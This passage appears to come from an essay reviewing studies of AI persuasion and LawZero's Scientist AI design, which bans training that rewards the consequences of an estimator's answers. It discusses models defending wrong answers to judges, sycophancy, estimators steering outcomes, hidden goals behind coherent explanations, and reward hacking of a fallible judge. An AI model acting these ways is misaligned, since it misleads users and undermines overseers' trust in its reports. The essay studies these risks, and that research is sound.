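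*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result from a small study in which 28 participants predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. When they saw the model's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Participants were predicting the model's own behaviour, so the explanations may have helped accuracy so little because they didn't describe how the model reached its answers.

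### Selecting replies that change beliefs

In experiments from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by changes in belief, which is more direct than asking people to rate an explanation. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models and rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's view. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the same kind of selection as choosing the best of 16 drafts, with the reader's predicted belief as the score.

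Among the freely available Llama models, selection increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The average gain was only 0.63 points for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar for selection to have much effect.

Training on persuasive material did not always reduce accuracy. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, with no detectable gain in persuasion. Accuracy fell with the method that did make the models more persuasive.

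False claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than under the standard instruction to provide facts, but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims, true or false, did predict persuasion, with about 0.3 points of opinion change per additional claim. Selection by the reward model also added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. The errors were probably a by-product of making more claims. If so, penalising false statements might make the explanations more accurate without reducing the incentive to pile up one-sided claims.

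The same experiments give some reason to doubt that models become much more persuasive by tailoring their responses to each reader. Giving the models information about a participant's views or background, or training them to use it, added 0.43 points on average and always less than 1. A reward for convincing readers would therefore favour a generally effective style much more than tailoring, at least in conversations like these, which lasted nine minutes on average.

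Current models are very persuasive even without special training. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several commercial models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. With eight hours of paid preparation and cash bonuses, these debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. The models, instructed to argue with information, moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

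The model's advantage depended on how many claims it made. Without restrictions, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

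Readers were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with readers' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Readers' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A developer who asks readers to rate how informative an explanation was may therefore reward false information about as much as true information. These results are correlational, though, since the researchers did not randomly assign true and false claims.

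Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to a model gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to a professional canvasser. This difference was no longer detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The models' effect on political opinion fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations.

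These studies show that volume persuades readers and that readers don't screen out errors. They are weaker evidence about how an estimator would explain its estimates, because the researchers told the models which side to argue, whereas people consult an estimator for a neutral account. Questions of political opinion also have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count how often readers accepted a wrong one.

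### Readers of forecasts

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead with help from a chat assistant. These forecasts could later be checked against the outcomes. One group used GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to reason like an expert forecaster by starting from how often similar things had happened, weighing arguments on both sides and stating its uncertainty. Another group used the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and ignore those past frequencies. The control group used an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

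The table gives each group's average error, scaled so that different questions are comparable. The last column shows how far the biased assistant's own forecast was from the outcome when the researchers asked it directly.

| Quantity | Control | Careful assistant | Biased assistant | Biased assistant's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 13% too high |
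| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 471% too high |
| Computing rate of the Bitcoin network | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | 57% too high |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 46% too high |
| AI papers published in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 322% too high |
| Roubles to the dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 70% too high |
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | |

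People with the biased assistant did as well overall as people with the careful one, and both groups did better than the control group. The Bitcoin question strongly affects this result. Without it, the errors are 0.40 for people with the careful assistant, 0.47 for those with the biased one and 0.67 for the control group, and the careful assistant's lead is small but statistically significant. Schoenegger and colleagues chose that comparison after seeing the data and warn that the pattern may not be robust.

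Advice this wrong could still help because participants could type any number, and some were probably far off on unfamiliar subjects, such as the number of flights in the world. For them, an estimate that was 50% too high, or even several times too high, would have been an improvement. Participants may also have discounted the assistant's figures or asked it for background instead. The errors alone can't show which of these happened.

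For the same reason, we can't tell from the study what the assistants' explanations contributed. The other two groups had a stronger model than the control group, as well as numerical forecasts and reasons for them. The forecasts were also of quantities rather than probabilities. The biased assistant's flaws came from an instruction to reason badly, with no pressure to hide them, whereas a model trained on readers' approval would tend to keep the flaws that readers miss.

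Readers can learn little about a probability's accuracy from how well its author argues for it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined more than 55,000 forecasts that people had submitted with written reasons to a large tournament. A language model scored each set of reasons on sixty features, and the combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the forecast's accuracy, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation. The score was better at identifying likely poor forecasters than at finding the best ones. These forecasters had not been trained with rewards for impressive reasons, so the correlation describes explanations written without that pressure.

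### Explanations that helped

The most encouraging result comes from questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares people who received different kinds of help from a model that was right 60 per cent of the time on its own. Participants got 48.5 per cent of the questions right with the model's prediction alone, 47.0 per cent with its predicted probabilities, 55.5 per cent with explanations by human experts, and 72.5 per cent with explanations by a language model.

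That group did better than the model itself, so its members can't simply have been copying it. They also recovered from wrong predictions more often than any other group. This comparison is especially relevant to estimators because people scored 25 points higher with written reasons than with bare probabilities.

Explanations improved people's answers here but not in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, most likely because readers here could check the explanations. An LSAT question contains nearly everything a person needs to follow the argument and find a flaw in it, while the multiple-choice questions that Steyvers and colleagues used required specialist knowledge. The judges in the RLHF experiment had the relevant passage, but three minutes was too little time to read several thousand words. No study compared these conditions directly, so this remains a guess.

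Participants in the LSAT study also gave the language model's explanations the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. The help they rated highest was therefore also the help that worked best. This is compatible with what Wen and colleagues found, because nobody had trained the model to write explanations that would raise the participants' ratings.

To find out how such training affects an estimator's readers, researchers would have to apply it only to the explanations, keep the estimates fixed, and then measure readers' judgements. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes roughly this kind of experiment, though not with forecasts. Its 693 participants judged whether texts were written by a person or an AI, with help from explanations from one of four training conditions. They made 7,455 judgements. People had written half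 of the texts and AI the other half.

In a pilot study for that experiment, explanations from some methods, including one trained on preferences supplied by an AI, seemed to push readers towards the verdict that a person had written the text. Average accuracy can hide this bias. Suppose neutral explanations let readers judge 70 per cent of each kind of text correctly, while slanted ones raise this to 85 per cent for human texts and lower it to 55 per cent for AI texts. Average accuracy is 70 per cent in both cases. The researchers therefore allowed for a different gap in accuracy between human and AI texts under each method. For an estimator, the equivalent would be to score readers separately on statements that turned out true and statements that turned out false.

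## Scoring an explanation only by its part in the prediction

Wen and colleagues trained language models that learned to defend wrong answers because their reward depended on what a judge would accept. Bengio and colleagues propose training the Scientist AI without a judge. Each of its explanations is a set of statements with a probability for each, and training scores those probabilities by how well they fit the data, each other and the final estimate. The score does not depend on whether readers see the explanation or what they think of it.

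### What the training rule forbids

Requirement 3.36 of the paper covers every part of training that could favour one estimator over another: the training objective, the rule for updating the estimator, and the choice between saved versions of it. None of these may reward, penalise, rank or select an estimator because of the "realized, predicted, or desired downstream consequences" of releasing its answers.

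A consequence is realised if it has happened, as when a shipping clerk rebooks her lorries after reading a forecast. It is predicted if a model calculates that she would rebook them, even if she never sees the forecast. A developer who adds a bonus for forecasts meant to keep bank depositors calm is rewarding a desired consequence. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explained why the ban must cover predicted consequences. An estimator that can model the effects of its own answers might find biased answers that would lower its future errors, and training could then favour those answers even if the estimator had no contact with the outside world.

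Bengio and colleagues allow a developer to compare saved versions of the estimator only on measures calculated from the fixed dataset. They have no separate rule for ratings of explanations, but their general rule covers such ratings fairly directly. If people rate the estimator's explanations and training reinforces the popular ones, the reward is a realised consequence of showing someone the explanation. Replacing the people with a reward model would still break the rule, because the reward would then be a predicted rating. This applies to both reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.

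Applying the paper to user satisfaction takes even less interpretation, because the paper already describes training on human feedback as rewarding effects on evaluators. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise attributes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to training that aims to please.

A harder case is a company that trains two estimators without using any ratings, releases both, and keeps the one with more satisfied customers. Customers' reactions play no part in the training, but the paper's introduction also rules out letting deployment results influence the selection of future estimators, so the company would at least violate the purpose of the rule. Companies usually choose between products this way, and over several generations the effect would resemble picking the most appealing of several drafts.

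Requirement 3.36 refers to the estimator, which leaves some doubt about the Explainer, the component that proposes statements for an explanation. A developer might think that ratings could train the Explainer as long as they never affected the estimator. Fornasiere and colleagues do hold the generating component to a lower standard of neutrality. But Bengio and colleagues count the Explainer's contribution as part of the full prediction. They also say that success for any trained component that chooses which tools to use should mean improving the training objective. That standard would rule out ratings if applied to the Explainer. The paper doesn't draw this conclusion, but it should, because the Explainer picks the statements that a reader sees.

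Ratings can still serve as data. An estimator can learn what clerks like from true records such as "On 3 March a clerk gave this explanation four stars." It can then predict the rating of a new explanation if somebody asks, but it isn't rewarded for getting a high rating itself.

The rule also applies only to training. When the system releases an answer, separate code called the Scaffold may take consequences into account if its criteria are explicit and open to audit. Its main safety check, the Guardrail, uses the estimator to predict how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the Scaffold withholds the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the recipe's chance of success at 55 per cent and the chance that releasing this figure would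 cause harm at 30 per cent, so the user gets no prediction.

A developer could reintroduce readers' approval as a criterion at this stage. The Scaffold might draft 16 explanations and release the one with the highest predicted rating. This would select for appeal as strongly as in the earlier calculation, even though the estimator's training didn't reward approval. The paper's examples of acceptable criteria include calibration, training loss and predicted harm. Approval isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive. An auditor could find such a rule in the code much more easily than a preference in the estimator's weights.

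### Exchanging equally likely futures

Requirement 3.36 concerns the reason for a training signal, but nobody can determine that reason directly from a loss function. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a mathematical condition about behaviour, Definition 5.2.

A permitted shuffle swaps possible worlds without changing any world's past or any event's prior probability. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin after the estimator releases its answer, a shuffle can swap each world where the coin lands heads with a matching world where it lands tails. An estimator is consequence-invariant if it always gives a statement the same probability as its shuffled counterpart. Such an estimator must give heads and tails 0.5 each.

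Almost every estimator will have lopsided errors like this early in training, so Bengio and colleagues require the training process to be invariant, rather than every estimator along the way. If training is likely to move an estimate for heads from 0.6 to 0.55, it must be equally likely to move an estimate of 0.4 to 0.45. Unlike a bonus for heads, a penalty for squared distance from 0.5 treats both errors alike.

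The Bayesian posterior satisfies the condition because it is a ratio of two prior probabilities. A permitted shuffle doesn't change the prior probability of any event, and the data belong to the past, so the ratio stays the same. Training an estimator towards the posterior therefore never requires it to favour one of two futures that are equivalent given the prior and the past.

Scoring an explanation this way can prevent the estimator from steering outcomes, as the paper's main example shows. A marker stands on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. If the estimator forecasts a step to the right with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, that forecast becomes the true probability, so rewarding accuracy does not stop the estimator from steering the marker.

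Suppose the estimator steers the marker towards +3 by giving a step to the right probability 0.75 whenever the marker is below +3 and 0.25 whenever it is above. One permitted shuffle exchanges left and right, so the condition requires a step to the right from +1 to have the same probability as a step to the left from −1. The estimator violates this because it gives the first step probability 0.75 and the second 0.25.

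As Bengio and colleagues point out, an estimator that steers the marker towards 0 still meets the condition. It gives probability 0.25 to a step right from +1 and the same to a step left from −1, which respects the symmetry while pulling the marker to the centre. In a variant where the marker moves around a circle from a random starting point, no position is special, so the condition rules out steering towards any of them.

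The condition has no effect where no suitable shuffle exists. Suppose a vivid explanation would convince the shipping clerk with probability 0.9. Exchanging the worlds where she is convinced with those where she is not would change that probability to 0.1, so this shuffle isn't permitted. This simple test therefore can't detect a preference for convincing her.

Bengio and colleagues argue that finer shuffles are always available, because one can swap equally likely values of the random noise that helps produce an event, and that an objective which rewards bringing about one of two equally probable outcomes must violate the formal condition. But the strength of the protection depends on how many such shuffles the estimator's questions can express. They call this a critical caveat and do not analyse it. They also say the condition is difficult to test from a system's behaviour, and they leave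 its exact relation to Requirement 3.36 for future work. For now, the plain ban on rewarding consequences gives developers much clearer guidance about ratings than the mathematics does.

They suggest one way to write an objective that obeys the plain ban. Training first fits the estimator's beliefs about the past, including the causes of past events, to the dataset. It then derives predictions about future consequences from those beliefs, and an operation called a stop-gradient prevents prediction errors from changing the beliefs. Training would then keep a belief about how readers think because it explains past records, and a convenient future could not be the reason. They have not yet analysed whether this objective also satisfies the formal condition.

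### Facts and reported claims

A model trained without reader ratings can still pick up persuasive habits from the text it imitates, because people write to sell, flatter and win arguments.

Bengio and colleagues respond with "contextualisation", which labels every record in the dataset as either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. A communication act records that somebody said something, with the source, place of publication and time. Most text falls into this category by default.

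An estimator whose explanations are scored only by their part in the prediction treats an advertisement as evidence about the advertiser. It has to explain why a company wrote that its paint lasts twenty years, and "the company wants to sell paint" may explain that better than "the paint lasts twenty years". The estimator can learn a lot about persuasion this way without learning to write advertisements.

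Someone still has to decide which statements count as facts and which as claims. LawZero's account lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The paper treats scientific theories that people communicate as claims for the estimator to evaluate, but it also lets designers treat some scientific statements as facts. A mistake could be serious because training treats factual records as true. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend checking the data and having the system abstain more often where errors might matter.

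The labelling might make the estimator very good at predicting who says what while giving it little practice at judging what is true, because nearly everything people know outside mathematics and measurement comes from communication acts. To address this, Requirement 4.6 makes the Explainer include the truth of a claim among its latent statements whenever a question involves somebody asserting that claim. The estimator then has to assign a probability to the claim itself, as well as to the event of someone making it.

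Suppose a storm has sunk a barge in a harbour channel, and the harbour office announces that the channel is clear. Before the announcement, the estimator gives "the channel is clear" a probability of 0.5. It also gives the announcement a probability of 0.9 if the channel is clear and 0.2 if it isn't. The posterior probability that the channel is clear is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

If an equally reliable pilot has inspected the channel independently and makes the same report, the probability rises to about 0.95. If he only repeats what the office told him, it stays at 0.82. An estimator that tracks both the channel and who talks to whom can therefore predict new reports better than one that only counts how often people make the claim.

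Bengio and colleagues expect facts about the world to play a central part in the best explanations because a single fact can account for many reports, in different languages and from people who have never met. They present this as an assumption to test rather than a result. It is most plausible for subjects with independent witnesses. Where everyone copies one source, or people repeat a claim because it flatters them, the reports provide much less evidence about whether the claim is true.

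### From latent statements to a probability

Suppose someone asks for the probability that the harbour will reopen by Monday. The estimator can answer directly or work with the Explainer as follows.

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of relevant latent statements. Here it proposes just one, z: "Divers have removed the barge from the channel."
2. The estimator gives z a probability of 0.8. The Explainer has no say in this number.
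3. The system draws a truth value for z, which comes out true in about eight draws out of ten.
4. The estimator gives the probability of reopening under the drawn value. It is 0.6 if the divers have removed the barge and 0.3 if they haven't.
5. The system repeats the draws and averages the results, which approach 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

The system can show the latent statements and their probabilities alongside its answer, as a trace of the reasoning. The clerk would then learn that the divers have probably finished but the harbour may stay closed anyway, and she could ask why.

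With a single latent statement, the system could calculate the average exactly instead of sampling. But twenty true-or-false statements have more than a million possible combinations, so it has to sample. In the harbour example, the average of ten draws would typically differ from 0.54 by about 0.04. The Explainer can also arrange its statements in a chain or a network to show which ones depend on which, and it can propose several sets of statements for the same question.

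Bengio and colleagues liken answering directly to fast intuition, and answering through the Explainer to slow, deliberate reasoning. The slower route should help most where intuition is weak, as it may be when judging a mathematical conjecture that comes with a proof sketch.

Keeping the two jobs separate prevents the Explainer from assigning probabilities to its own suggestions. If it suggests that the harbour master has secretly sold the harbour, the estimator can give this a probability of 0.001, and the suggestion will hardly affect the average. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful prover that nobody needs to trust. The comparison is somewhat generous, because a verifier has a fixed procedure for rejecting bad proofs, whereas the estimator has only its own learned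 probabilities.

Fornasiere and colleagues also expect the arrangement to make hidden goals easier to find, because predictions have to be based on causal statements that people can inspect. But this applies only to predictions that use the Explainer. If the estimator answers directly and the system then adds statements for the reader, those statements play no part in the answer.

The estimator uses its probabilities for the latent statements to predict the recorded data, and training adjusts those probabilities in response to prediction errors. A statement therefore contributes through its effect on prediction, much as in existing methods that train language models on how well their reasoning predicts. The paper describes the Explainer's role but gives no formula for training it. Consistency would not determine which statements the Explainer should propose either, because a perfectly coherent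 estimator reaches the same average whichever statements are proposed, even if the selection is slanted.

### When the explanation and the estimate disagree

Suppose the estimator's direct answer about the harbour is 0.9, but its probabilities for the explanation imply 0.54. At least one of its numbers must be wrong. The paper doesn't specify a formula for the penalty, but if training used the squared difference, the penalty would be 0.36², or about 0.13. Writing about the divers more vividly would not reduce it.

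The penalty can't identify the faulty number, however. The table shows three ways to remove the disagreement.

| | Barge removed | Reopens if removed | Reopens if not removed | Implied estimate | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| Lower the direct estimate | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Raise both conditional probabilities | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
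| Raise them differently | 0.8 | 0.875 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Changing only the probability that the divers removed the barge can't produce 0.9, since every weighted average of 0.6 and 0.3 lies between those two numbers. But raising the conditional probabilities to 1.0 and 0.5 gives 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the explanation now supports the original estimate perfectly. The last row is just as coherent, although it assigns a higher probability to the harbour reopening if the barge is still in the way.

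An explanation can therefore be coherent without being true. A reader who saw the third row might even find it more convincing than the second, because it makes reopening certain once the divers have finished.

The conditional probabilities must also be scored against data. Suppose the dataset contains 100 similar closures in which divers cleared the channel in time, and the harbour reopened by the deadline in 60 of them. A conditional probability of 0.6 has an average Brier score of 0.24 on these cases, while 1.0 has a score of 0.40. Under the logarithmic score, a single harbour that stayed closed would make the penalty for 1.0 infinite. Training on either score pushes the conditional probability back towards 0.6. If other records support the 0.8 and the 0.3 in the same way, then 0.54 is the only coherent estimate.

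This works only if past closures are relevant to the coming Monday. Bengio and colleagues therefore require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event. It can be uncertain which mechanism is correct, but the estimator can't use one that applies only to Monday.

Sparse data provide much less protection. If the dataset contains only one similar closure and the harbour reopened on time, a conditional probability of 1.0 fits the record perfectly, and only the prior pulls the estimate lower. For some latent statements, such as what the harbour master privately intends, there may be no confirmed cases. The data can then constrain the probability only through what the statement helps to predict.

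### Could the estimator learn a coherent fiction?

If coherence is so easy, a capable estimator might build a network of false statements that support one another. Bengio and colleagues make several arguments that bear on such coherent fictions, though they don't use that term.

They argue that an explanation that is merely plausible, and doesn't really support its conclusion, must violate the consistency constraints among its probabilities. The original harbour numbers do violate them, but they no longer do after someone adjusts the conditional probabilities to match the conclusion. The estimator supplies both the conditional probabilities and the conclusion, so a single fault could distort both.

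The stronger argument relies on the number of constraints an explanation must satisfy. A statement about the channel has to fit its paraphrases and translations, the statements it implies or contradicts, and the measurements and reports connected with it. A fiction would have to fit all of these and still predict the data, so it would usually need a longer description than the truth, and the prior gives less weight to longer descriptions. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, a fiction that needs 20 more bits than the truth starts with about a millionth of its weight. The fiction can make up the difference only by predicting the data better.

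This is a good reason to doubt that training would produce an elaborate conspiracy theory, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would produce small errors. On a topic with few records, changing a conditional probability from 0.6 to 0.7 needs hardly any extra description and may not contradict anything in the dataset. Many such changes in the same direction could still mislead a reader badly.

When the evidence doesn't settle which of two accounts is true, the posterior should average them. If the data supported the second and third rows of the harbour table equally, the estimate would be 0.72. An ideal estimator would therefore be more uncertain when the evidence doesn't rule out a fiction, instead of telling a confident story, although a real network might settle on one account and ignore the other.

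The ban on rewarding consequences also helps because it keeps training from directly favoring false explanations that readers find convincing. A reader-based reward would preserve the errors that persuade people. False explanations can still remain under predictive-consistency scoring, but only because they fit the data or the data can't show that they are false.

### Could a preference arise by accident?

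Training could still, by chance, produce an estimator with a preference. Bengio and colleagues address this with a theorem about dangerous estimators. They call an estimator dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the Guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount.

The theorem groups estimators into bands by training loss, so that the estimators in each band are about equally far from the posterior. The probability of ending up with a dangerous estimator is at most the product of two quantities, the largest share of dangerous estimators in any band before training and the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

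The proof is short, but showing that both quantities are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one estimator in a hundred made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

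But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. A single tendency to underrate emotional harm could cause all of them. Bengio and colleagues say the number is only an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They also acknowledge that the argument for rarity can fail if dangerous errors lie in directions where the estimator can vary without increasing its loss. Nobody can calculate either quantity directly for a real system. Researchers could refute a claim of rarity by finding many dangerous estimators in one band, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

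Even if both quantities are small, the theorem offers little protection against persuasive explanations. Its argument that harm is rare assumes that harm requires many coordinated errors in the estimator's probabilities. But a habit of proposing vivid or one-sided statements could have one simple cause, and the probabilities given for those statements could all be accurate.

### Knowledge the estimator doesn't express

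A system's statements might also fail to reflect what it has learned. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). It is hard to solve because people can train a system to give answers they would recognise as correct, but have no such answers for facts they can't observe.

Suppose the estimator's network detects a pattern in tide-gauge readings that shows the barge has drifted back into the channel, but every inspector still believes the channel is clear. If the estimator has learned to interpret "the channel is clear" as "an inspector would say the channel is clear", it will give the statement a high probability despite the information in its network.

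Bengio and colleagues reply that the distinction between facts and reported claims lets people ask for the probability that a channel is clear, separately from the probability that an inspector will report it clear. If the design works, the first might be 0.3 and the second 0.9. The estimator should be able to interpret new statements about facts, because Requirement 4.6 gives it practice at separating facts from reported claims and because the statements use the same language as the records.

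Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem. A network might contain information that it can't express in words, so no latent statement would reveal it. The most worrying case is a part of the network that pursues its own goal while producing coherent explanations. They argue that such a goal would either show up in the explanations or require a sustained pattern of wrong probabilities, which training penalises and their theorem treats as rare. This argument therefore depends on the theorem's assumptions.

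Bengio has defended a more modest goal, in which the system may omit information it has but doesn't confidently assert falsehoods. The 2026 paper makes this precise by counting confident errors. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, a confident error is an estimate above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. If the estimator converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, such errors become vanishingly rare among those questions. The proof assumes this convergence, so it isn't evidence that convergence will happen.

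Most useful questions have uncertain answers, so Bengio and colleagues also consider statements about the probability itself. The prior and the data determine whether "the posterior probability of reopening is between 0.5 and 0.6" is true, even though it may be uncertain whether the harbour will reopen. With enough computing power, the estimator could in principle work out whether the statement is true.

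This weaker form of honesty suits a Guardrail better than a person who reads explanations. A Guardrail can block an action whenever the estimator is unsure, but the clerk has to decide about her lorries anyway. An explanation that omits what the network has learned from the tide gauges may lead her to the wrong decision, even if every statement in it is honest.

When asked after his talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of latent statements could drift away from the ordinary meaning of their words. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested checking the meanings against those of a normal language model. Such a check could detect odd uses of familiar words, but it would help less with ideas that the normal model doesn't have.

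### Estimates that only approximate the posterior

The estimates will contain errors because the exact posterior cannot be computed in practice and real datasets are finite. Bengio and colleagues reply that their claims about accuracy apply in the limit of enough data and computation. Short of that limit, they recommend safety margins and abstention. For example, if a Guardrail must block any action with a probability of harm above 0.05, and its estimates can be wrong by 0.02, it should approve only actions with an estimate below 0.03.

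The margin depends on knowing the size of the error, and the paper leaves the measurement of errors due to limited computation to future work. The Explainer can help by breaking a hard question into easier ones. More draws make the average more precise but can't correct bad probabilities. With the conditional probabilities of 1.0 and 0.5 from the harbour example, even a million draws would give an average very close to 0.9.

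Approximation errors also don't create a reward for influencing readers. Bengio and colleagues are right that a training process can be inaccurate without favouring any outcome in the world. For someone who relies on an explanation, an accidental error may still be as harmful as a deliberate one, but accidental errors are less likely to concentrate where readers fail to notice them.

### What LawZero has built so far

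The 2026 paper doesn't provide a finished algorithm or report any experiments. LawZero's press release for it, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Of the later accounts, *AI Safety* (September 2026) refers to the Scientist AI as a set of design requirements, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* presents it as a system that researchers are still building.

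Bengio and colleagues propose asking the same question in different words or languages and comparing the probabilities, or checking that contradictory statements don't both receive high ones. They also propose inspecting the Explainer's statements, and comparing the estimator's answers about a fact with its answers about who would assert it. The full design starts from a randomly initialised network, but they suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data with their objective could provide earlier evidence. The proposed tests would examine whether the estimator's statements are coherent and mean what they appear to mean. They would not measure how an explanation changes its reader's beliefs, so a separate experiment would have to compare readers' probabilities with the estimator's.

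## Language models trained on how well their reasoning predicts

Other researchers have already tested simpler methods based on an idea like LawZero's. They have a language model write out its reasoning before it answers, and reward the reasoning for leading to answers or probabilities that match the record. In the purest versions, nobody has to read or approve of the reasoning.

### Reasoning as a latent variable

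Let x be a question, y its recorded answer, and z the reasoning that the model writes in between. The model could write many different versions of z, and each would lead it to give y a different probability. The overall probability of y is the average of these, weighted by how likely the model is to write each version:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

LawZero's Explainer also leads to an average of this form, but there p(z | x) is the probability that a latent true-or-false statement z is true, whereas here it is only the probability that the model writes the free text z.

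Suppose x asks whether a ship docked on time, and the records show that it did. Half the time, the model writes about the ship's speed and then gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. The other half, it writes about the weather and gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. The overall probability is 0.6, so the logarithmic score is ln 0.6 = −0.511.

Nobody can add up the probabilities for every text a model might write, so researchers often work with a lower bound. The logarithm curves downwards, which means that the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). Therefore

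log p(y | x) ≥ Σ_z p(z | x) log p(y | x, z).

The right-hand side is easy to estimate by sampling a few texts and averaging their scores. In the example, it is (−0.105 − 1.204)/2 = −0.655. Training that raises the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the true score.

In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) identify the gap between the two sides as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It compares how often the model writes each text with how often it should, given the answer. In the example, the model writes the speed text half the time and the weather text half the time. Once we know that the ship was on time, Bayes' rule gives the speed text a weight of 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for the weather text. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.144, which equals the gap between −0.511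 and −0.655.

The gap closes only if every text the model might write leads to the same probability, so the bound is biased against varied reasoning. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.55 whatever it wrote would have a bound of −0.598, better than −0.655, even though 0.55 is worse than 0.6. Tang and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging the probabilities from several texts before taking the log. In the example, averaging over two texts raises the expected bound to −0.583, and averaging over four raises it to −0.545.

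Training on the bound makes the model more likely to write texts after which the answer had a high probability. It also makes the answer more likely after whatever text the model wrote, which can raise the score without improving the reasoning. Tang and colleagues suspect that this happened in their experiments on short mathematical answers, where giving this second change too much weight seemed to make the model memorise answers despite poor reasoning.

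### Two early methods

In 2023 two groups published ways of training on this formula. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, Hu, Jain, Bengio and colleagues trained a model to write each piece of reasoning with the probability it has given the correct answer. In the ship example, the model would write about speed three quarters of the time and weather one quarter. A method that maximizes reward would tend towards writing only about speed.

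Each text's score was the probability that the original language model assigned to the reasoning and the answer together. With only 10 labelled examples, a model with 6 billion parameters learned to separate opinion from fact in film reviews with 71.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.3 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. With 50 examples, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead. On sums with three numbers, where the model could use a simple calculator, the method reached 95.2 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning reached 72.1 per cent.

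Hu and colleagues also tried a standard reward-maximizing algorithm on the sums, and it got only 30.6 per cent right. Its outputs earned high rewards although they were spurious and called the calculator incorrectly. The language model that supplied the reward could not distinguish good reasoning from bad, and the algorithm exploited its mistakes. So replacing the human reader with another fallible judge doesn't prevent over-optimization. Hu and colleagues say that their own method does not address miscalibration.

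*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) used a cruder test, in which reasoning succeeds only if it ends in the right answer. Its algorithm keeps one successful piece of reasoning for each question, replaces it whenever a new attempt succeeds, and trains the model to produce the reasoning it has kept. On a set of school mathematics problems, this gave 74.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.6 per cent after training on reasoning written by people. A simpler method, which sampled several attempts and trained on the successful ones, reached 77.9 per cent.

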